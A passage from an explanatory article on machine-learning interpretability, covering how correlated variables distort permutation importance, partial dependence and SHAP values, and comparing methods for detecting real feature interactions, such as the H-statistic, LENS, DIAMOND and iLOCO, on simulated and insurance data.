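NID uses a neural network's weights, and Integrated Hessians uses the second derivatives of the network's predictions. Archipelago, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap work with any model, and the last two are based on Shapley values.

The first three rows are the most informative because their scores come from the same fitted models. Energy and H² also use the same grids, so they differ only in H²'s denominator, and removing it raises recall from 0.48 to 0.88. The separate hstats code gives almost the same result for H² as Gao and Sun's own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the gap.

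They examined 96 of the runs to see what had gone wrong. Of the false pairs in H²'s top 15, 88% joined two variables that had no effect on the outcome, as in Greenwell and colleagues' example. They then compared every true pair with every false pair from the same run, making more than 350,000 comparisons. Energy ordered 99.4% of them correctly, and H² reversed 7.5% of the ones energy got right. Because false pairs greatly outnumber true ones, even this error rate can fill the top 15 with false pairs. With 425 false pairs, it puts about 32 of them above a typical true pair.

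In the reversed comparisons, the median ratio of main-effect variance to interaction energy was 736 for the true pairs and 103 for the false ones, as the reversal condition requires. In one run of F4, with 30 variables and 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but H² ranked only five of them in its top 15. The other ten were pairs of irrelevant variables, with energies at least ten thousand times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

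The low score for iterative random forests is harder to interpret. The theory behind path-based scores assumes threshold rules that share no variables, and several of the test functions do not have this form. For example, the function that Greenwell and colleagues used contains a sine curve and a parabola. The method does poorly on this benchmark, but the methods might rank differently on a benchmark of biological threshold rules.

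Gao and Sun designed the comparison and use energy as the ranking step of their own method, LENS, so they had an interest in the result. That matters little for energy's advantage over H², which is large and well explained by the algebra. Energy's advantage over TreeSHAP is 0.01, which is best treated as a tie, but energy can be computed from predictions alone, whereas TreeSHAP requires the stored trees. The comparison did not include FAST, TreeHFD or Greenwell and colleagues' score, so it doesn't show where they would rank.

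The definition of a true pair also affects the recall figures. In F1 to F10, a pair counts as true if both variables appear in the same term of the formula, however weakly they interact, and a term with three or more variables counts as all the pairs it contains. Gao and Sun calculated the strength of all 104 true pairs in the ten functions and found that 40 had interactions smaller than 2% of the standard deviation of the function's values. Of those, 38 came from splitting up larger terms, and the other two had no interaction at all because their terms are additive over the range of values that the variables take. Some of the pairs that lower a method's recall are therefore too weak to matter to an analyst.

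## What goes wrong when variables are correlated?

Permutation importance, partial dependence, the H-statistic and marginal SHAP values all change some of a row's values while keeping the others fixed. When variables are correlated, many of the resulting rows are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Some of the resulting rows are mathematically impossible. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) covers telescopes that record flashes of light in the atmosphere. One variable in such data is the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling that column alone produces rows whose density values don't match their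 brightness, width and length.

Predicting outcomes for such combinations is extrapolation. A tree always returns a prediction, because its leaves cover every possible combination of values, including those that no training row has. A row in an empty part of a leaf's region gets the average outcome of the training rows elsewhere in that region, however distant they are.

Suppose half of all patients have both fever and cough, and the other half have neither. The true risk is 80 with a fever and 0 without one, and cough has no effect. A tree that splits on cough fits these patients just as well as one that splits on fever. A random forest considers only a random subset of the variables at each split, so it will contain both kinds of tree. If the two kinds are equally common, the forest predicts as follows.

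| Fever | Cough | Share of patients | True risk | Trees that split on fever | Trees that split on cough | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | ½ | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| no | no | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The forest predicts the risk of every real patient correctly. Shuffling cough gives half the patients the wrong value, which moves their predictions by 40 points and raises the mean squared error by ½ × 1600 = 800. Shuffling fever also raises it by 800, so cough appears as important as fever even though it is irrelevant to the risk. With the true risk function, fever would score 3200 and cough 0. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because its patients would also have both symptoms or neither.

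### Hooker and Mentch's simulations

Hooker and Mentch found the same problem when the variables are continuous. In their smaller experiment, the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect. Both variables range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training rows lie close to the diagonal of a square and leave its top-left and bottom-right corners almost empty. They fitted a random forest to such data 100 times.

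In the bottom-right corner, $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so the right prediction is close to 1. Some trees put this corner in the same leaf as the bottom left, where both variables are low, and predict a value close to 0. Other trees put it in the same leaf as the top right, where both are high, and predict a value close to 1. The forest averages the two, so its prediction is too low. When you shuffle $x_2$, a row from the top right can land in this corner. Its prediction then falls even though $x_1$ has not changed, which makes $x_2$ appear important.

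The larger experiment has ten variables and a linear truth:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Hooker and Mentch generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows, with every variable uniform between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ranked the variables by permutation importance. When all the variables were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression gave the same order, which matched the coefficients. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked them above $x_9$ too, although its coefficient is larger, at 1.2. The linear regression kept the correct order, because a linear model fitted to a linear relationship also predicts correctly in the corners that contain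 no data.

Distant leaves do not fully explain this result, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal effects and both scores rose. Hooker and Mentch add that two variables that rise and fall together produce a larger combined signal, so the trees split on them more often and fit them better near the ends of their ranges. Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch fitted 100 of them to the two-variable data, predictions varied much more from network to network in the empty corners than near the diagonal, and this variation raises the error after shuffling.

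They also lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size and the correlation. As the number of rows increased, the overstatement went away when the correlation was weak and shrank when the correlation was strong.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-variable experiment in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The forest's scores for the correlated pair rose again, but this time the neural network's stayed close to their values for independent variables. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the same as the noise variance, so it had learned almost exactly the linear function. A flexible model can therefore pass this test, but only if its predictions are right where there are no data, and nobody can check that from the data.

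### The same fault in curves, H-statistics and SHAP values

In the fever example, setting cough to "yes" for everyone gives half the patients a prediction of 80 and the other half 40, an average of 60. Setting it to "no" gives an average of 20. The partial dependence curve therefore shows cough adding 40 points to the risk, even though it adds nothing.

Hooker and Mentch saw similar errors in individual conditional expectation curves. As a precaution, they draw each curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the row's other values. They warn against averaging just the solid parts, because that could credit one variable with the effect of another. Deciding which values are plausible also requires an estimate of how the variables depend on one another.

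Herbinger and colleagues note that the H-statistic has the same problem because it is built from partial dependence functions. This is how H² reached 4 at the clinic where nobody had both symptoms. Extrapolation can also create an interaction in the fitted model. In Hooker and Mentch's two-variable forest, the prediction depends on $x_1$ alone near the diagonal and on both variables in the corners, so the two variables interact in the model even though $x_2$ is irrelevant.

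Herbinger and colleagues tested this on a case where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was $x_2$ plus some noise, and a fourth variable had no effect. They fitted a support vector machine, a smooth model rather than a tree ensemble, to 300 or 500 rows. The H-statistic was above zero even for the fourth variable, and for $x_3$ it was high enough that an analyst might have reported an interaction, depending on the threshold.

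Marginal SHAP values also require predictions for rows that combine values from different observations. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, and it explained about 92% of the variance on test data. For one neighbourhood with a median house value of $8,800, the model predicted $6,000. The neighbourhood's SHAP value for the property-tax variable was $448,000, because the calculation used predictions as low as minus $1 million for rows that mixed its values with those of other neighbourhoods. Permutation importance was also inflated. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, while the variance of house values is 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled data were worse than predicting the average for every neighbourhood.

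The random forest in the same study was much less affected. A forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes, so it cannot fall outside their range. This limits the errors but makes them harder to notice. A predicted house value of minus $1 million is obviously wrong, but a predicted risk of 40 for a patient with fever and no cough looks reasonable.

### Interactions that the data cannot settle

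Correlation can also make it impossible to tell whether two variables interact. Among patients who have both a fever and a cough or neither, four different rules give the same predictions. The risk could be 80 for patients with a fever, those with a cough, those with both, or those with at least one, and 0 for everyone else. The first two rules are additive, while the third has an interaction of 80 and the fourth has one of −80.

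Friedman and Popescu point out that if the true relationship is a curve in one variable, a model can reproduce the curve with that variable alone or with an interaction between it and a close correlate. For example, if $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$ and both average zero, then $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are nearly equal for every row. The first function is additive, so its H² is 0. The second has flat partial dependence curves, so its H² is 1. Models with almost identical predictions on the data can therefore have H² values as different as 0 and 1.

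A tree ensemble chooses between such models one split at a time. A path has to split on $x_1$ repeatedly to follow a curve in $x_1$. After the first split, splitting on $x_2$ may reduce the error nearly as much as splitting on $x_1$ again, or slightly more by luck, and a path that uses both variables can introduce an interaction.

Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to favour variables that the path has already used. Where the usual algorithm splits on the variable with the largest improvement in fit, $Z_j$, theirs picks

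$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; \kappa_j Z_j,$$

where $\kappa_j$ is 1 for a variable that has not yet appeared on the path and a constant $\kappa > 1$ for one that has. Suppose the path has already split on $x_1$, another split on $x_1$ would improve the fit by 100, and a split on $x_2$ would improve it by 104. With $\kappa = 1.1$, the scores are 110 and 104, so the tree uses $x_1$ again. The incentive does not keep $x_2$ out of the model. Other trees can split on it, as can branches of the same tree where $x_1$ has not appeared, and a sum of trees that each use one variable is additive.

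They advise setting $\kappa$ to the largest value that does not make predictions worse on held-out data, because a larger one would also block genuine interactions. But accuracy may hold up only because the competing models predict alike. If the true function were $x_1x_2$, a large $\kappa$ could hide the interaction with little loss of accuracy. The rule favors the simpler model but gives no evidence that it is the true one.

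The incentive works only while the trees are growing, so it can't repair a finished model. Friedman and Popescu say that associations other than collinearity can also produce false interactions, and that the incentive is less effective against some of them. Their simulated example used independent variables, so it did not test the incentive.

### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional averaging avoids the extrapolation of marginal averaging by using only plausible rows. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two methods serve different purposes. Marginal SHAP values are true to the model because they credit only variables that the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they share credit among variables that carry the same information.

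The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, where the marginal SHAP value of variable $i$ is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, and explain the row where all three equal 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, because you can predict each of those two variables fairly well from the other.

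Chen and colleagues also predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not in the model, so its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the variables in the model. The nonzero value is misleading if you want to know how the model works, but it can be useful for detecting bias. For example, a lender might leave a sensitive variable out of its model and still depend on it through correlated variables.

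They then ran one test for each purpose. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan data and ranked each applicant's variables by SHAP value. They set the top variables to their means one at a time and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell far more when they used the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a variable to its mean in a linear model changes the prediction by exactly its marginal SHAP value.

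The second test is better evidence, because neither method had a built-in advantage. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because they could assign importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. The advantage depends on the model, though. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated variables, and found that this spread the importance without conditional values.

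Other researchers still recommend one method in general. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, concludes that the conditional approach is causally unsound and recommends the marginal one. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, argues instead that marginal values mislead when variables are highly dependent, because the model's output at implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance.

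The purpose seems to me the better guide than either general rule when the purpose is clear.

 

US lenders, for instance, have to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes, and a factor the model never used would be a poor answer. A biologist looking for genes to test, by contrast, needs to see relevant genes even if the model never used them. Marginal values still depend on the model's extrapolations, though, and conditional values are still hard to estimate. One proposed compromise is to group correlated variables and give each group a joint score.

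### Remedies and their costs

Conditional permutation applies the second approach to importance scores. You replace a variable's values with new ones that are plausible given the row's other variables, rather than shuffling them freely. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. The other main remedy is to remove the variable and refit the model, which avoids predictions at implausible combinations of values.

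| Method | Fever | Cough | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 800 | 800 | Predictions and outcomes |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | An estimate of each variable given the others |
| Refitting without the variable | 0 | 0 | One training run per variable |
| Refitting without both | 1600 for the pair | 1600 for the pair | One training run per group |

Conditional permutation leaves both symptoms unchanged, because each determines the other. Refitting without fever does not increase the error, because the model can use cough instead. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. In their ten-variable experiment, conditional permutation and three ways of refitting gave similar rankings, and all of them ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when the two were correlated. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores. The score for $x_1$ falls from 0.167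 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ is 0.9, which puts it below $x_7$, at 0.044, although $x_7$ has half the coefficient. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated variables together and then refitting, as in the last row of the table.

The choice of importance measure can change which variables an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest to hourly bicycle rentals with 14 variables. Temperature ranked high by Breiman's permutation importance, but low when they shuffled each column and refitted the forest. Someone screening variables with Breiman's measure might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

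Conditional permutation is only as good as its estimate of the dependence. Borgonovo and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Replace each variable's values with the matching quantiles of a normal distribution.
2. Predict the variable of interest from the others, and shuffle the prediction errors among the rows.
3. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions, and convert the results to the variable's original scale.

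They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if the variables are jointly normal after the first step (that is, if a Gaussian copula describes their dependence). In the Boston regression, the procedure cut the zoning variable's score from about 220 to 0.72. An alternative based on knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the dependence among the real ones, cut it only to 54. In the ten-variable experiment, both came close to the correct conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network, but their scores varied more for the random forest.

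Zhu and Apley object that underestimating a variable is just as serious as extrapolating. Suppose two variables have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their effects nearly cancel in the data, so a method that divides up the variance of the predictions would score both near zero. But each will matter if someone later controls the two variables separately. Their own scores use accumulated local effects, which are computed from only small changes to each row, so the scores avoid extrapolation without being lower for correlated variables. They report that these scores agree with permutation and SHAP rankings when the model extrapolates well, and are more reliable when it does not.

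Herbinger and colleagues' results also favour accumulated local effects. They simulated an outcome in which the effect of $x_1$ reverses depending on whether $x_3$ is positive, and checked whether their region-splitting method split on $x_3$ first. With correlations up to 0.7, it always did. At 0.9, with a neural network, it did so in all 30 runs using accumulated local effects, in 97% using SHAP values and in 70% using partial dependence. This problem did not show up in the network's test error. However, accumulated local effects rely on small changes in a variable, which are impossible for a yes-or-no variable. Switching fever from "no" to "yes" creates the same impossible patients as before.

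Because most remedies are expensive, Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test of whether you need one. It measures extrapolation in a random forest directly:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data before training. This baseline variable is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle one variable. For each row, find the training rows that share its leaves, and calculate their average distance from it.
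3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline variable instead.
4. Compare the two sets of distances. Randomly swapping the two labels within each row, many times over, shows how large a difference could arise by chance and gives a p-value.

A low p-value means that shuffling the variable sends rows to leaves whose training rows are unusually far away. Foote and Krizanc simulated 500 rows with eight variables, two of them correlated at 0.75. The p-values for those two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the six independent variables were well above 0.5. The test also flagged two variables that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These are strongly dependent but have a correlation of zero, so a table of correlations would not have revealed the dependence.

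In another simulation, six of the eight variables formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 inside each group. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent variables last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. The test flagged only the six correlated variables. When one group's correlation was only 0.25, its p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, and its permutation scores were barely inflated. On real data about 178 wines, the variables whose ordinary and conditional importance differed most also had the lowest p-values.

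The test is less able to detect dependence when there are many variables, because distances between rows become more alike. Foote and Krizanc found that with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent variables rose as the number of variables increased from 10 to 250, whichever distance measure they used. For gene data, they first combined 630 genes into seven components and tested those.

They also treat conditional permutation as the true importance, which makes the results harder to interpret. For correlated variables, the conditional score is lower than the ordinary one even when the model is perfect everywhere (0.033 versus 0.167 in Borgonovo and colleagues' case), so a gap between the two does not prove extrapolation error. A low p-value shows that the forest's predictions were based on distant rows, but whether those predictions were wrong depends on the true relationship in a region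 without data.

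## How can a real interaction be told from fitting noise?

After ranking pairs of variables by interaction strength, you still need a cutoff. A cutoff of zero is too low, because a fitted tree ensemble shows at least a slight interaction for nearly every pair, even when the data contain none.

### Why nearly every pair seems to interact

Suppose fever and cough have additive effects on risk, so they don't interact, and outcomes scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a sample with 100 patients in each of the four symptom groups, each group's average outcome has a standard error of 2 points. The estimated interaction is the effect of cough among patients with fever minus its effect among patients without fever. It combines the errors of all four averages, so its standard error is 4 points. A tree with four leaves reproduces the four averages, so it contains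 an interaction of about that size. A tree grown on 400 other patients is as likely to have an interaction of the opposite sign as one of the same sign.

Trees can also produce a false interaction that recurs in every sample. Suppose fever adds 40 points and cough adds 20, and 60% of patients have a fever. A tree with three leaves splits on fever first. It then splits the patients with fever on cough, because they are the larger group and splitting them lowers the error most. In this tree, cough adds 20 points for patients with fever and nothing for the others, and more data doesn't change that. Later trees in a boosted ensemble correct most of the error, but some can remain.

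Testing many pairs increases the number of false positives. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs, so a test that wrongly passes 5% of non-interacting pairs would pass about 60 even if no pairs interacted. Methods that select a list of pairs therefore try to limit the false discovery proportion, the share of selected pairs that do not really interact. The average of this proportion over repeated samples is the false discovery rate.

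### Refitting to data without interactions

Friedman and Popescu saw that an H-statistic means little until you know what value it takes when there is no interaction. Friedman and Popescu estimate this null distribution with a form of bootstrap, a method that simulates new datasets from the original one:

1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the data by limiting every tree to two leaves.
2. Subtract its predictions from the outcomes to get the residuals, and shuffle the residuals among the rows.
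3. Add the shuffled residuals to the additive predictions to make artificial outcomes.
4. Train the full model on these outcomes with the original settings, and calculate its H-statistics.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

With $p(i)$ for the row whose residual lands in row $i$, the artificial outcome is

$$\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \big(y_{p(i)} - F_A(x_{p(i)})\big)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, they instead draw each row's class at random, using the probability from the additive model.

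The artificial outcomes contain no interactions, but the variables keep their real values and the main effects remain. False interactions caused by correlated variables or small trees should therefore appear in the refitted models too, so the original model must show a stronger interaction to stand out. If the original data do contain an interaction, the additive model misses it and leaves it in the residuals. Shuffling the residuals turns it into extra noise, which probably makes the comparison a little too strict.

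The ten refits that Friedman and Popescu used can show that a statistic is unusual, but they can't give a small p-value. The usual p-value comes from ranking the original statistic among the $B$ refitted ones:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of refits with a value at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

It cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.09 for ten refits.

This limit becomes severe when you test every pair. Gao and Sun correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. To keep $k$ of $m$ pairs at the 5% level, it needs $k$ p-values at or below

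$$\frac{0.05\,k}{m\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1m)}$$

Declaring three of 1,225 pairs significant requires p-values of at most 0.15/9,418, or about 0.000016, and therefore about 63,000 refits. At seven seconds each, these would take about five days on Gao and Sun's graphics processor. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is valid only under some kinds of dependence between the tests, would still need about 8,200 refits.

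Gao and Sun ran 100 refits on each of 440 simulated datasets, and the procedure never kept a pair. You can get smaller p-values from the same refits by assuming a normal null distribution and using only its mean and standard deviation. When they did this for H² on data with three interacting pairs among 1,225, the test kept 74 pairs on average, including the three true ones. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant variables. The H² of such a pair is high in some fits and low in others, so a normal distribution describes it badly.

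### Shuffling the outcome

PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), a procedure by Herbinger and colleagues, tests single variables instead of pairs, so 50 variables need 50 comparisons. It measures how much the shapes of each variable's individual curves differ from row to row. It then shuffles the outcomes among the rows, refits the model, and measures the curves again, repeating this 100 or 200 times. PINT flags a variable as interacting if its original score is higher than about 95% of its scores from the refits, but doesn't identify which other variables are involved.

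PINT worked well in small simulations. In the earlier example where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, it almost always flagged both and never flagged $x_3$, the near-copy of $x_2$, or the irrelevant fourth variable. In another simulation with no real effects, it flagged each variable in about 5% of 1,000 runs, as intended. In a random forest for bicycle rentals with ten variables, it flagged only the hour and the working-day variable.

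Shuffling the outcome removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so the refitted models can only fit noise. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. They prove that its false-positive rate is at most 5% plus an extra term, which is zero if the learning algorithm is no more likely to find a false interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. They expect this condition to hold in most cases, because a model is less likely to fit noise when there are real effects to fit, but the condition can fail when variables are strongly dependent.

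Shuffling the outcome also fails for the tree with three leaves. That tree's false interaction of 20 points exists only because cough has a main effect. Shuffling removes the main effect, so the refitted trees would show little sign of the false interaction. The additive bootstrap keeps the main effect and would reproduce the false interaction, so it is the safer comparison for tree ensembles with strong main effects.

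### Leaving out one variable, then both

Another approach looks for interactions in the prediction error. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, build on refitting importance. Let $\Delta_j$ be the rise in error when you train the model without variable $j$, and $\Delta_{jk}$ the rise when you train it without both $j$ and $k$. Their score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

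For Model A's patients, leaving out either symptom raises the mean squared error by 800, and leaving out both raises it by 1200. The score is 800 + 800 − 1200 = 400. For Model B's patients it is 800 + 1025 − 1425, which is also 400. Both scores equal the interaction energy, because the two single terms each include the error from losing the interaction, while the joint term includes it only once.

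Correlation between variables can make the score negative. If half the patients have both symptoms and the other half have neither, a model needs only one of the symptoms, and the score is 0 + 0 − 1600 = −1600. Little and colleagues present this as a second use for the method, since a strongly negative score reveals a pair of important variables that can replace each other. But correlation can also hide a real interaction. In the earlier data where 80% of patients with fever also have a cough, Model A's score is 512 + 512 − 1536 = −512, although its interaction is still 80 points.

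The plain version trains the models on half the rows and tests them on the other half. Each test row gives its own score, and the average and spread of these scores give a confidence interval. Testing every pair of 50 variables this way takes 1,276 models. A faster version trains thousands of small models, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the variables. It predicts without cough by averaging the small models that never used cough, so it needs no further training. But it can score only ensembles built this way, not a random forest or boosted model you already have.

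Little and colleagues checked that, given enough rows, their 90% intervals contain the right value about 90% of the time or more. But for the plain version, that value is the score of the particular models that the method trained. This score is not exactly zero even when two variables are irrelevant, because models trained with and without them differ slightly, so with enough test rows the interval excludes zero. In Gao and Sun's data, which had three true pairs, the plain version returned 399 pairs and the faster version returned 488.

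Little and colleagues predicted the acceptability of 1,728 cars from 15 yes-or-no columns, and one of the strongest interactions they found was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors". These are categories of a single variable, and no car belongs to both, so the interaction reflects how the data were coded.

### Artificial copies as controls

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, a method that needs only one trained model. It uses knockoffs, the artificial copies of variables that also appeared among the remedies for correlation. *Transfer Learning in Genome-Wide Association Studies with Knockoffs* defines them by the property that swapping any of the variables with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The copies are also made without looking at the outcome, so they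 carry no information about it beyond what the originals carry.

DIAMOND trains a model on the real variables and their copies together, then scores all pairs. A pair that includes a copy can't be a real interaction, so DIAMOND uses the number of such pairs above a cutoff to estimate how many of the other pairs above it are false. The user chooses a target false discovery rate, and DIAMOND sets the cutoff to meet it.

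This works only if false pairs of real variables score about as high as pairs with copies. Ordinary interaction scores don't meet this condition because they also include main effects, which copies don't have. Chen and colleagues therefore remove the main effects from the scores first. DIAMOND then kept the false discovery rate below a target of 0.2 for neural networks, tree models and others on the functions F1 to F10, the benchmark that Gao and Sun also used. Two alternatives based on permutation p-values missed the target, as did DIAMOND when the main effects were not removed.

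The method depends on good copies, which require a model of how the variables are jointly distributed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the copies with independently shuffled columns, DIAMOND still met its target but detected fewer interactions. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the variables in these simulations were independent, and for independent variables a shuffled column very nearly has the swap property anyway.

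### Does a second model learn the same pattern?

LENS, Gao and Sun's method, uses the fact that noise differs between samples. It trains two models on separate data and asks whether the second repeats the interaction that the first found:

1. Split the rows into three parts, for discovery, confirmation and evaluation. Train one model on the discovery part and another, with the same algorithm, on the confirmation part.
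2. For each pair, calculate the discovery model's two-variable partial dependence on a grid and subtract the main effects. The remaining table is the pair's interaction pattern, $r_D$. Its strength, $a$, is the square root of the interaction energy.
3. Calculate the same table, $r_C$, for the confirmation model, averaging over the evaluation rows.
4. Multiply the two tables cell by cell, average the products, and divide by $a^2$. The result, $\theta$, is the share of the pattern that the second model reproduces.
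5. Test whether the reproduced strength, $\theta a$, exceeds a minimum, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all the pairs.

In Model A, every cell of the fever and cough table is 20 or −20. If the second model had the same pattern with 15 in place of 20, $\theta$ would be 0.75. In the noise example, an interaction of 4 points gives a table of 1s and −1s. A second sample is as likely to reverse the signs as to keep them, so $\theta$ averages zero.

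LENS computes its p-values from the evaluation rows, which avoids the limit on refit tests. Each row gives its own estimate of $\theta$, so a few thousand rows can produce extremely small p-values from only two trained models. Testing 1,225 pairs took about four minutes.

Replication can't remove errors that both models share. Two trees with three leaves would contain the same false interaction of 20 points, and $\theta$ would be 1 however small that interaction was. LENS therefore requires the reproduced strength to exceed the largest of three amounts: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions (Gao and Sun's "scale floor").

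### Results on data with known interactions

Gao and Sun compared LENS with the other methods, except PINT, on 20,000 simulated rows with 50 variables. In one design, three pairs interact and three other variables have main effects. Another design has only the main effects. They repeated each design 20 times. All the methods they compared used XGBoost models, except the faster iLOCO and FAST.

| Method | Pairs returned (3 are true) | Share of them false | True pairs found | Runs that returned a pair when none was true |
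|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 3.0 | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| DIAMOND | 4.0 | 18% | 93% | 90% |
| FAST | 20.0 | 85% | 100% | 30% |
| H² with refits, normal p-values | 74 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| H² with refits, rank p-values | 0 | none returned | 0% | 0% |
| iLOCO, plain version | 399 | 98% | 100% | 45% |
| iLOCO, faster version | 488 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

LENS returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of the 20 runs and one extra pair in the other. In the design without interactions, nearly all of DIAMOND's false pairs joined two variables with main effects. The fitted model had treated a little of those curved effects as an interaction between the two variables, and the copies, which have no effects, could not produce the same false interaction.

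On F1 to F10, LENS with XGBoost returned no false pairs but found only 62% of the true ones. DIAMOND found 31%, and 7% of the pairs it returned were false. FAST found 90%, but half the pairs it returned were false. The pairs that LENS missed were mostly weak. Among the 64 true pairs whose interactions exceed 2% of the standard deviation of the function's values, LENS found 91% and DIAMOND 45%. That cutoff equals the scale floor, which favors LENS, but with a cutoff of 1% LENS still found roughly twice as many as DIAMOND.

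LENS did worse when the data included near-copies of variables. In another design, $x_0$ and $x_1$ interact, and two other variables are noisy copies of them, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its original. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS with XGBoost returned the true pair and two false ones in which a copy replaced an original, so two-thirds of its list was false. Both models had learned part of the interaction through the copies, so the false pairs replicated, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. DIAMOND with XGBoost returned a smaller share of false pairs, 35%, but missed the true pair in nearly half the runs.

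### How much depends on the floor

The clean lists depend heavily on the scale floor. Gao and Sun recalculated the XGBoost results for several values:

| Scale floor | Runs without interactions that returned a pair | F1 to F10: share false | F1 to F10: stronger true pairs found | Insurance pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 24% | 100% | 13.0 |
| 1% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 13.0 |
| 2% (default) | 6% | 0% | 91% | 12.0 |
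| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 1.2 |

Without the minimum strength requirement, LENS would have returned 7.2 pairs instead of 3.0 in the design with three true pairs. More than half would have been false, a worse result than DIAMOND's. Raising the significance level from 1% to 20% changed none of the lists in the simulations, so in practice the minimum strength determines which pairs LENS keeps.

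Gao and Sun chose the 2% floor because it was the smallest value they tried that gave nearly clean lists in the designs without interactions and nearly exact ones in the design with three pairs. They chose it using different random seeds but the same designs, so the good results on those designs are partly due to that choice. They also ran every method in the comparison themselves. The results on F1 to F10 are better evidence, since other researchers devised those functions and DIAMOND did as well there as its own paper reports. The large gap between LENS and the refit and leave-out tests doesn't depend on the exact floor, because even without one the LENS list is about a tenth as long as the shortest list from those tests.

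An analyst can replace the 2% with the smallest effect that matters in practice. For an insurance price table, a minimum effect of 0.01 on the logarithm of the claim rate means that an interaction must change the rate by at least about 1% to be included.

### French motor insurance

In real data nobody knows which pairs truly interact, so Gao and Sun judged a list of pairs by how much it improved an additive model. They modelled how often policyholders claim, using 678,013 French motor policies with nine variables, which form 36 pairs. They split the data five different ways, each time holding out a fifth of the policies for testing, and averaged the results.

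LENS kept 12 pairs on average. Adding them to the additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36 (85% to 96% across the five splits). The 12 pairs with the highest energy gave only about 71%, so replication improved the choice of pairs as well as setting their number. The 12 pairs lowered the test error by only about 1%, less than half of the gap between the additive model and the full XGBoost model.

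The results for individual pairs show why strength alone is a poor guide. The bonus-malus level in the table is a rating based on the driver's claims history.

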